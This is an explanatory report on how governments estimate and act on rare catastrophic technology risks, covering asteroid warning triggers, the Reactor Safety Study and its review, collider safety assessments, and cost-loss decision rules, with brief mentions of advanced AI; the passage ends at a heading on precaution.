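# Government institutions for unlikely but catastrophic technology risks, and what they suggest for advanced AI

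## What these institutions are and what makes their task hard

A low-probability, high-stakes risk is an event that is unlikely in any given year but would cause far greater losses than an ordinary accident. Examples include reactor meltdowns, laboratory escapes of engineered pathogens, severe pandemics and large asteroid impacts. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in the climate and threats from emerging technologies. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, points out that the criteria behind that list remain unclear.

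Governments have made standing bodies responsible for some of these hazards. A standing body is a permanent institution with a continuing mandate for a risk, unlike a committee that ministers appoint after a disaster and dissolve once it has reported.

The category is wider than "global catastrophic risk", which has no settled definition among researchers. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) limits the term to risks that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. A reactor accident would kill far fewer, but it creates the same administrative problem because the people in charge must prepare for something they have never seen and probably never will.

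### Expected loss, and a career in which nothing happens

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Many specialists call this product "risk". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with WASH-1400, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

A hazard with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 1,000,000). A dangerous type of road that kills about 1,000 people every year has the same expected loss, but governing it is a very different job. Over a 40-year career, the official responsible for the roads can sort about 40,000 deaths by place and cause, and can check whether a new speed limit reduced the number. The official responsible for the rare hazard has a 96 percent chance (0.999⁴⁰) of never seeing the event in a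 career of the same length. It takes 693 years for the chance of at least one occurrence to reach one half.

Suppose this second official does excellent work and halves the yearly probability. That prevents 500 expected deaths a year, or 20,000 over the career. The chance of an uneventful career rises from 96 to 98 percent, so nobody could tell from the outcome whether the official had done anything. There is still a 2 percent chance that the disaster happens anyway and makes the good work look like failure. A legislature therefore has to judge such a body by something other than results, such as the quality of its estimates or how its staff perform in drills.

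The same arithmetic is why the body has to be permanent, since a committee that starts work only after the event starts after a million people have died. Yet several of the 16 people interviewed for *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), all of whom work on the governance of AI or biotechnology, said that better arrangements come only after a disaster of some size. A UN official responsible for health security policy said in an early 2020 interview that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees partly through personal contacts, so the study cannot show how widespread the opinion is.

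A government faces many unlikely hazards at once, so the chance that at least one will strike is higher than the chance of any particular one. If it faces ten independent hazards, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one strikes within 40 years is about 33 percent. This is a reason for someone to monitor all the hazards together. At the international level, Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks or to look out for new ones.

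The average yearly death toll from asteroid impacts is very different from the toll in a typical year. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis* (2010), a chapter of an American expert report on near-Earth objects, puts the expected toll at 91 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 3 to 7 for shark attacks and 36,000 for earthquakes. The asteroid figure comes from a model, while the other two are based on recorded deaths. The committee expected impacts to kill no one in most years and an enormous number of people in an extremely small number of years.

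Before astronomers began a systematic search for objects more than a kilometre wide, the same calculation gave over 1,000 deaths a year. The estimate fell because they found about 85 percent of these objects and established that none of those had a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next century. An expected loss thus depends partly on what people know, so an institution can lower it by gathering information, even if the hazard itself stays the same.

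The weakness of measuring a risk by its average deaths per year is that this treats a million deaths in one year as equal to a thousand deaths in each of a thousand years. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, warn against this averaging for asteroids because impacts with local effects are far more numerous than those with global effects, and a single average obscures the worst cases.

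### Risk and uncertainty

All of this assumed that somebody knew the probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of what changes when nobody does. He used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they do not, generally because the case is too unusual to belong to any such group. A fire insurer with ten thousand houses on its books faces risk, because it can predict roughly how many will burn, though not which ones. A government that asks whether a new kind of laboratory will cause a pandemic faces uncertainty, because it has no large group of similar laboratories from which to estimate the probability.

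Knight thought his distinction makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated decision, since that person acts on a best guess either way. But he found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any decision as wholly isolated, unless a whole fortune or a life was at stake. Catastrophes come close to that exception, because a country that loses a large part of its population cannot offset the loss with good years, as an insurer can after a bad year.

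Decision theorists still use Knight's terms to distinguish decisions "under risk" from decisions "under uncertainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives fair dice and coins as the only clear-cut cases of risk. It treats nearly every real decision as one under uncertainty, which people sometimes simplify by acting as if they knew the odds. That simplification is reasonable for a valve with a long, well-documented failure record. It is much less reasonable for a new type of component, whose failure rate experts have to estimate by judgement and should keep revising. Risk and uncertainty are therefore better treated as ends of a scale than as separate categories.

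Asteroid impacts lie near the "risk" end. Nugent and colleagues simulated the orbits of five million near-Earth objects over 150 years and counted three collisions with Earth. Scaled to the roughly 22,800 real objects estimated to be over 140 metres wide, this gives a yearly chance of about 9 in 100,000, or one impact in 11,000 years. One collision more or less would have changed the estimate to 12 or 6 in 100,000. Still, an estimate from 1958 was 4.6 in 100,000, and two recent ones are both 4, which is good agreement for an event that nobody has recorded at that size. Other published estimates in their comparison range from 1 to 50 in 100,000, so even here the probability is only roughly known. The loss is harder to estimate than the probability. An object 180 to 200 metres wide might kill no one if it fell in the ocean, but has a small chance of affecting a million people if it fell on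 a crowded region.

Reactors are somewhere in the middle, because there is good data on pumps and valves but there have been very few meltdowns. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI are towards the other end, because there is no long run of comparable cases, the technology changes while analysts study it, and people can alter the danger by what they choose to build.

### False alarms and missed alarms

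A body that acts on probabilities will make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning of, or response to, a disaster that doesn't happen. A missed alarm is a disaster for which the warning or response came too late or not at all. Statisticians call these false positives and false negatives.

Scientists would mostly rather leave a real effect unproven than announce one that does not exist (a false positive). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a possibly defective aircraft engine to show why that preference can be wrong for safety decisions. Flying with a bad engine could kill everyone on board, so grounding the aircraft is worth the risk of an unnecessary delay. When either error could do serious harm, as when regulators decide whether to restrict a useful chemical on incomplete evidence, the right balance is open to dispute.

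"False alarm" is a slightly unfair name for a warning that correctly reports a small risk, even if the disaster never happens. The global asteroid network issues a warning when the chance of impact exceeds 1 percent. If its estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 warnings issued near that level will end with no impact. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that the network gave its first notification under this rule on 29 January 2025, for the asteroid 2024 YR4, when the probability of impact was 1.3 percent.

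A textbook case of a missed alarm occurred on 15 February 2013, when an asteroid that nobody had detected exploded 30 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shockwave blew out windows and injured more than 1,600 people. According to Setopati, a Nepali news site, astronomers were expecting a different asteroid that day and had correctly predicted that it would pass 27,700 kilometres from Earth.

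Chelyabinsk was a failure of detection, but an alarm can also fail when everyone has the data. Changing an asteroid's orbit takes years to decades, so the National Research Council warned that governments might have to begin before they were confident that an impact was coming. Without a plan to act at some probability well below certainty, they could decide too late.

An institution that lowers its threshold for acting will miss fewer real threats but raise more false alarms, and raising the threshold has the opposite effect. It can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better information.

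### Four jobs

Standing bodies do four main jobs, and many do more than one.

- Watching and warning: the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of astronomers and modellers that NASA coordinates, tracks asteroids and tells governments when one may hit.
- Licensing: a nuclear regulator such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a company may build and run a reactor, and on what conditions.
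- Reviewing research: a biosafety board at a university examines proposed experiments with engineered organisms and can demand stricter containment or refuse approval.
- Declaring emergencies: the Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare an outbreak a public health emergency of international concern, after hearing a committee of experts.

The jobs differ in how much the institution can control. A licensing authority can prevent the hazard from arising, because nobody may start a reactor without its consent. A warning network can only report what it finds and rely on others to act. The two errors also differ from job to job.

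| Job | Too much caution | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and warning | A warning, then no event | An event without warning |
| Licensing | A safe plant refused or delayed for years | An unsafe plant in operation |
| Reviewing research | A harmless and useful experiment blocked | A dangerous experiment approved |
| Declaring emergencies | Trade and travel disrupted for an outbreak that fades | A declaration after the disease has spread |

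The public can tell that a warning was false when the predicted date passes without a disaster, but it hardly ever learns that a refusal was wrong, because a plant that was never built has no safety record. This makes it hard to measure whether licensing and research review are too cautious. It is also hard to measure whether they are too lax, because disasters are rare.

This report covers asteroids alongside reactors and laboratories, even though nobody causes an impact, because the institutions that deal with asteroids have the most explicit numerical protocol in this field. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) sets out the impact probability and object size at which each action should begin, and gives a reason for each threshold. SMPAG, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, is a forum of space agencies that plans how to deflect an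 asteroid. Space agencies can also act on a warning. In NASA's DART test, a spacecraft struck an asteroid moon about 150 metres wide and changed its orbital period by 33 minutes.

The asteroid case lacks an opponent, since no company profits from an asteroid or has a motive to conceal one, and an asteroid does not change course in response to a rule. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that separates external hazards such as asteroids from those tied to human activity, such as biological agents and AI. He considers the potential of external hazards to end humanity low, and finds much more uncertainty about the human ones. The asteroid protocol is therefore a good model of how to write down a rule, but its numbers are a poor guide for hazards that people create.

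### Limits and triggers

The rules of these bodies contain two kinds of number, and official texts often call either one a "threshold". A tolerable-risk limit is a stated level of estimated risk above which an activity must change or stop. A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that starts a named action when it is met. SMPAG's work plan uses thresholds in the second sense, where crossing one "would trigger a specific set of actions".

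A regulator might set a limit on risk by requiring that a reactor's core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage its fuel, stay below 1 in 10,000. A plant can exceed this limit without anything happening at the site, for example when a new study of local earthquakes raises the estimate. The plant's emergency plan might also set a trigger, such as a radiation monitor reading above which the nearest villages must evacuate. A plant well within its limit can still reach the trigger, because a serious accident there is unlikely but still possible.

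Limits and triggers call for different judgements. Setting a limit requires deciding how much danger an activity's benefits can justify, while setting a trigger requires weighing false alarms against missed ones, given how long the response takes. Asteroid risk has triggers but no limit, because there is no activity to stop. The 1 percent warning rule therefore doesn't imply that governments consider a 0.9 percent chance of losing a city tolerable.

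These institutions' tasks follow a rough order. They must first estimate the probability of an accident that may never have happened, and then justify acting on an estimate that could be badly wrong. Next, they must set a limit on tolerable risk and decide what will trigger warnings and responses. To enforce these decisions, they need legal powers, independence from those they oversee, and money and trained staff through decades without an accident. They must also avoid overreacting and keep the public's trust through false alarms. Governments now setting up institutions for advanced AI face the same tasks, with a much shorter record to draw on.

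## Estimating the probability of an accident that has never happened

In the early 1970s, American officials wanted to know how often a power reactor would melt its fuel, but the country's commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a meltdown. When there are no accidents to count, analysts can break the accident into smaller failures that have happened before, calculate which accident rates are too high to fit the clean record, study near misses, or ask experts. All of these methods can go wrong, and for the smallest probabilities, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can be larger than the estimate itself.

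### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event, such as the failure of the emergency cooling, to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Analysts join these faults with "and" gates, where all of them must occur, and "or" gates, where any one is enough. If the faults are independent, their probabilities multiply at an "and" gate. At an "or" gate, the probabilities roughly add if they are small.

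Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years and has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100. The core melts only if normal cooling stops and both pumps fail, so the yearly chance is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Engineers can calculate this figure without ever having seen a meltdown, because pump failures and cooling losses are common enough to count.

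The multiplication is only correct if the pumps fail independently. Suppose 1 in 20 pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood in the room they share or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. The probability that a shared cause stops both pumps is then 0.0005 (0.05 × 0.01), and separate failures add about 0.00009 (0.0095²). This raises the yearly chance of a meltdown to about 1 in 17,000, six times the first estimate.

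Adding a third identical pump makes the error much larger. Simple multiplication now gives 1 in 10 million, but if the shared causes disable all three pumps, the real probability is still about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times higher. Engineers call the failure of several components from a shared cause a common cause failure. The more backups a design has, the more its calculated safety depends on the assumption that they fail independently.

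### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full-scale use of these methods on nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Sixty people worked on it over three years, and it cost about four million dollars. They used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system on those paths would fail. The inputs were failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves, and error rates for operators and maintenance crews.

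Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction (1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000). For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, the central estimate meant a 1-in-200 chance each year of a melt somewhere in the country.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that most core meltdowns would kill nobody. It combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, and put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. The worst case it reported had 3,300 early deaths and a probability of about 1 in a billion. Its summary for the public said that 100 reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

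Members of Congress had misgivings about the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the tree method sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the true uncertainty was greater than a factor of 5. Lewis made the same distinction on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said he had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had overestimated or underestimated the risk, but he thought they had greatly understated their uncertainty.

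The reviewers gave several reasons. Some of the data were very thin, and the team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. The team also dealt poorly with failures that share a common cause. One calculation estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which operators insert to stop the chain reaction, would all fail. If the rods fail independently, each with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, that chance is 1 in a trillion. If 1 in every 100 single failures spreads to the others, it is 1 in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures and got 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher, and no evidence favoured one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". In such cases they preferred to give only an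 upper and a lower bound.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress the commission's response. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the public summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, but its staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident paths (Hendrie, 1979). This was a sensible compromise, because an error that affects two designs equally largely cancels out when an engineer compares them.

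Some in the nuclear industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work for the electric utilities' research institute, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars 13 times too small, so it agreed with Lewis's main point that the study had understated its uncertainty.

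On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. On balance, the accident helped the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances that require a shutdown) as important risks, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. Official inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of the study's method, and the NRC says the method now plays a major role in its regulation.

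None of this showed that the estimate was right. American reactors had accumulated about 400 reactor-years by then. The chance of a meltdown in that time would have been 2 percent at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 10 percent at 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range.

### Comparing the estimate with the record

American reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is still the only meltdown at a large commercial plant in the country. That gives a rate of one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's estimate. But a single event is weak evidence about a rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000.

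Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect one meltdown at the study's rate. There have been three such accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the study's rate were right, the chance of three or more would be 8 percent, which is low but not low enough to refute it. However, three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which brings the total to five reactors. If meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be only 0.4 percent, so the estimate looks wrong when meltdowns are counted by reactor.

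A single tsunami knocked out the cooling at all three Fukushima reactors, so counting them as independent accidents repeats the mistake with the pumps. The count also depends on whether it includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the study did not cover, and several partial meltdowns in early reactors of other types. On either of the simple counts, the rate is 3 to 5 times the study's central estimate. This is within or right at the edge of the range that Rasmussen's team gave, although their reviewers had thought that range too narrow.

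### What a clean record rules out

A record with no accidents can still give an upper limit on the probability of one. Suppose n reactor-years have passed without a meltdown, and each had the same probability p of one. The chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

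With the 200 reactor-years available in 1975, the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5 percent a year. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year was 300 times lower, so nearly all the support for it came from the fault and event trees. Confirming a rate that low from an accident-free record alone would take 60,000 reactor-years, or 600 years with 100 reactors.

One member of the Lewis group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that event and fault trees could ever give high confidence in an accident probability well below the limit set by operating experience, because a reactor has too many possible accident paths, known and unknown. Some of his colleagues replied that if the study had missed an important path, the early stages of such an accident should have appeared during several hundred reactor-years of operation. No such early stages had appeared, with the possible exception of one fire.

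The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are alike. The space shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. That record ruled out only loss rates above about 12 percent. Even this limit did not apply to *Challenger*'s final launch, because the morning was much colder than for any earlier launch and the cold stiffened the rubber seals in the booster rockets.

### Near misses

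In a near miss, some but not all of the failures that lead to a disaster occur. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes using a plant's risk model to judge how serious an actual event was, such as the discovery of a broken emergency pump. The analyst sets the probability of that failure to 1 and recalculates the tree. If one of the two pumps in the earlier example had been broken for a whole year, and the other pump's chance of failing was independent of this, the chance of a meltdown that year would have been 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

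Analysts can also use a failure to correct the tree itself. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, operators found that the emergency shutdown system did not work. NRC staff divided this one failure by 659 reactor-years of experience and got about 0.0015 failures per reactor-year. If operators test the system monthly, a fault lasts two weeks on average before anyone finds it. The chance that the system is broken when the plant needs it is therefore about 6 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues noted that this was four to five times the figure in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

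It is hard to judge how close a near miss came to being an accident. On 22 March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules on keeping their cables apart. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves and the only remaining source of water was a pump meant for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time.

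Rasmussen's team calculated that such a fire had a 1-in-300 chance of melting the core. Lewis and colleagues did not trust this calculation because it assumed that the last four valves could fail at random at any moment, which implied a 63 percent chance that they would fail sooner than they did. In fact, the valves stopped working because frequent use had emptied their shared air tank. By the same logic, the reviewers wrote, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next. They declined to give their own probability and thought people had spent too much effort arguing over whether the fire was a near miss and too little learning from it.

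The reviewers concluded that, since nobody could show that a tree included every common cause, the main protection had to come from dealing with the events that start such failures. Most of these events were known, and they listed eight, including fires, floods, earthquakes and human error.

### Expert judgement

When there are no data on an accident, analysts have to rely on expert opinion. Lewis and colleagues defended this by pointing to horse races, where the final odds are the opinions of experienced people and match the results remarkably well in the long run. But handicappers see the outcome of every race they judge, while an engineer asked how likely a reactor's main pressure vessel is to burst has never seen one burst. The reviewers wanted extra caution for any result that depended heavily on such an opinion.

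Structured methods of questioning experts are meant to make up for the missing feedback. The organisers question each expert separately, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and record the reasons. In some versions they also ask test questions to which they know the answers, and give more weight to experts whose ranges usually contained the truth. The test questions show who is overconfident about familiar things, but not who is right about an event that has never happened, and they do not help if all the experts have learned the same mistaken theory.

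The choice of experts matters too. The *Reactor Safety Study* had an eminent panel on the effects of radiation, but Lewis and colleagues found that its members did not cover the full range of scholarly opinion and so understated the uncertainty.

Institutional pressure can also distort estimates. After the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The fleet eventually lost 2 flights out of 135. The engineers had made their estimate without large statistical trials. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that applies the case to advanced AI, points out that risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices.

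### The collider reviews

Particle colliders are a harder case, because the accident that people feared has no component failures to count. In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start, and some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but mentioned another possibility, the "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), his comments seem to have set off the controversy he was trying to prevent.

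*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a summary of the conditions for a disaster at RHIC. The summary is an event tree that describes likelihoods in words instead of numbers. Strangelets must exist, which is conceivable. They must form reasonably stable lumps, which is unlikely. They must have a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one. Finally, RHIC must be able to make them, which is exceedingly unlikely.

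Brookhaven asked a group of physicists for a report. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, dated September 1999, concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" the scenarios and that there was no reason for delay.

The reviewers also used evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Heavy nuclei, some with energies as high as RHIC's, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The 3/n rule applies to these natural collisions too. The reviewers assumed that RHIC would produce about 200 billion collisions between gold nuclei over ten years. If the Moon had survived a million times as many equivalent collisions, the upper limit on the chance of a disaster would be 3 in a million over RHIC's lifetime.

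As with the shuttle, the trials may not be alike. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed, and a strangelet might break up as it passed through the rock. In a collider the beams meet head-on, so their products can be almost at rest. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had the same problem with black holes at its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), since a fast one made by a cosmic ray could pass straight through the Earth. Its first safety group found no conceivable threat in 2003. A second group agreed in 2008, relying on a better natural experiment with white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole and have survived cosmic rays for a very long time.

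*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the British physicist Adrian Kent, argued that the cosmic-ray limits were not enough reassurance on their own. Kent converted the limits into expected deaths. One published limit for RHIC was 2 in 100 million, which allowed up to 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. The Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the Brookhaven group relied mainly on theory rather than on the cosmic-ray limits.

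He also thought scientists' normal habits were unsuitable for this question. In everyday research, it is reasonable to ignore an idea with a 1 percent chance of being true. When the subject is the end of the world, he wrote in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, even a 1-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high". He favoured having one team argue that the experiment is safe and another look for flaws, and he offered his paper as a contribution to the second effort.

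### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. When experts calculate that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, they have really calculated its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

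Suppose that experts argue that the probability of a disaster is one in a billion, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and that the disaster would have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the argument were flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

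The chance that the experts' argument contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also cite work that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

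"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where an argument can fail: the underlying theory, the model built on it, and the calculation. An asteroid forecast, for example, needs a theory of gravity, a model of the bodies involved and correct arithmetic. If the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 99 percent chance, the whole argument has a 97.9 percent chance of being sound (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99).

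Theories in this field sometimes fail. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, later advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's explanation of why accelerators of the time could not make black holes.

The weakest number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because there is then no argument from which to calculate it. If that chance is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. The formula therefore cannot provide a trustworthy estimate, but it does show which number people should be debating.

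When an estimated probability is one in a billion, nearly any correction for uncertainty raises it, because there is almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, more uncertainty could just as well make the true probability lower. For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters, since it might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Like the two-pump calculation, this one has the weakness of assuming independence. If 1 flaw in 10 is an error in physics that both arguments share, the total is about one in 10 million. The collider reviewers used both theory and cosmic rays, which therefore gave more assurance than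 two theoretical arguments from the same school would have.

The formula also helps show which estimates in the *Reactor Safety Study* are credible. The estimated core-melt rate of 1 in 20,000 is high enough to test against later experience, and it has held up fairly well. The estimate of one in a billion for the worst accident is much less credible, because the chance that the study missed a shared cause of several failures, or modeled the spread of radioactivity wrongly, could easily be higher than that.

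### Signs of a bad estimate

A probability given without an error range is the easiest warning sign to spot. CERN's physicists published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 safety report, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed, combined with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is, would give a probability of 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰. A summary for the public can also drop the range given in the technical work. Lewis and colleagues found that the public summary of the *Reactor Safety Study* did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty in its probabilities.

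Another sign is the lack of a proper outside review. Rasmussen's team circulated a draft and received about 90 letters of comment. But the final report was nearly a foot thick and so hard to follow that critics could not trace its calculations, and the team ignored or evaded some of their good objections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did better with its next major study. It published a second version of that study in June 1989 as a draft for review, and two groups examined it, one sponsored by the NRC and the other by the American Nuclear Society.

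Reviewers who work for the project are also a warning sign. The staff director of the *Reactor Safety Study* was an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Brookhaven's reviewers were university professors, but one, Wit Busza, led an experiment waiting to run at RHIC. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 report worked at CERN, although a committee of outside physicists then checked it. Complete independence is hard to find in such fields because the people who understand an experiment well enough to judge it usually want to see its results. Review by rivals can partly solve this problem. A team at CERN also concluded that RHIC was safe, even though, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes, CERN could have benefited from a delay at Brookhaven.

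## Justifying action when the probability is uncertain

Suppose a ministry must decide whether to permit a new laboratory for research on engineered pathogens. The research should bring benefits worth $500 million a year. An escape would start a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. Stricter containment would cost $100 million a year and prevent nine out of ten escapes. A pessimistic expert puts the yearly chance of an escape without it at 1 in 1,000, and an equally respected optimist puts it at 1 in 100,000. The ministry can approve the laboratory as proposed, require the containment, or refuse permission. These figures are invented to help compare the rules that real institutions use.

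### The cost-loss rule

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected gains and losses of each option and favours the option with the highest total. For decisions about protection, it reduces to a short rule. Protection costs C whether or not the disaster happens. Going without protection has an expected cost of p × L, where p is the probability of the disaster and L is the loss that the protection would avert. Protection is worth buying when C is less than p × L, which means:

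p > C / L

The containment would avert 90 percent of a $1 trillion loss, so L is $900 billion. The ministry should require containment if the yearly chance of an escape is above 1 in 9,000 ($100 million / $900 billion). Refusing to allow the research would also avert the remaining $100 billion of the loss, but it would give up a further $400 million a year, the value of the research minus the cost of containment. Refusal is justified only if the yearly chance is above 1 in 250 ($400 million / $100 billion).

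| Yearly chance of an escape without containment | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 9,000 | Approve as proposed |
| From 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 250 | Require containment |
| Above 1 in 250 | Refuse permission |

One expert's estimate is above the 1-in-9,000 threshold for requiring containment, and the other's is below it. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the ordinary average of their estimates, about 1 in 2,000, and the ministry should require containment. The pessimist's estimate accounts for nearly all of that average. The geometric mean would be 1 in 10,000, which is below the threshold, so using it would lead the ministry not to require containment.

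Officials can sometimes apply the rule without settling on a probability. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead even if nobody can say which figure in that range is most likely. Similarly, if the experts agreed only that the chance of an escape was between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 300, containment would be the best option anywhere in that range.

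The rule also corrects a tendency to ignore unlikely disasters. In a passage that City Journal quotes, Sunstein writes that a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths deserves at least as much attention as a 50 percent chance of 200. The expected loss is 100 deaths in both cases. People who buy insurance knowingly pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. A government with the same attitude would act at a lower probability than C / L.

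### Weak and strong precaution

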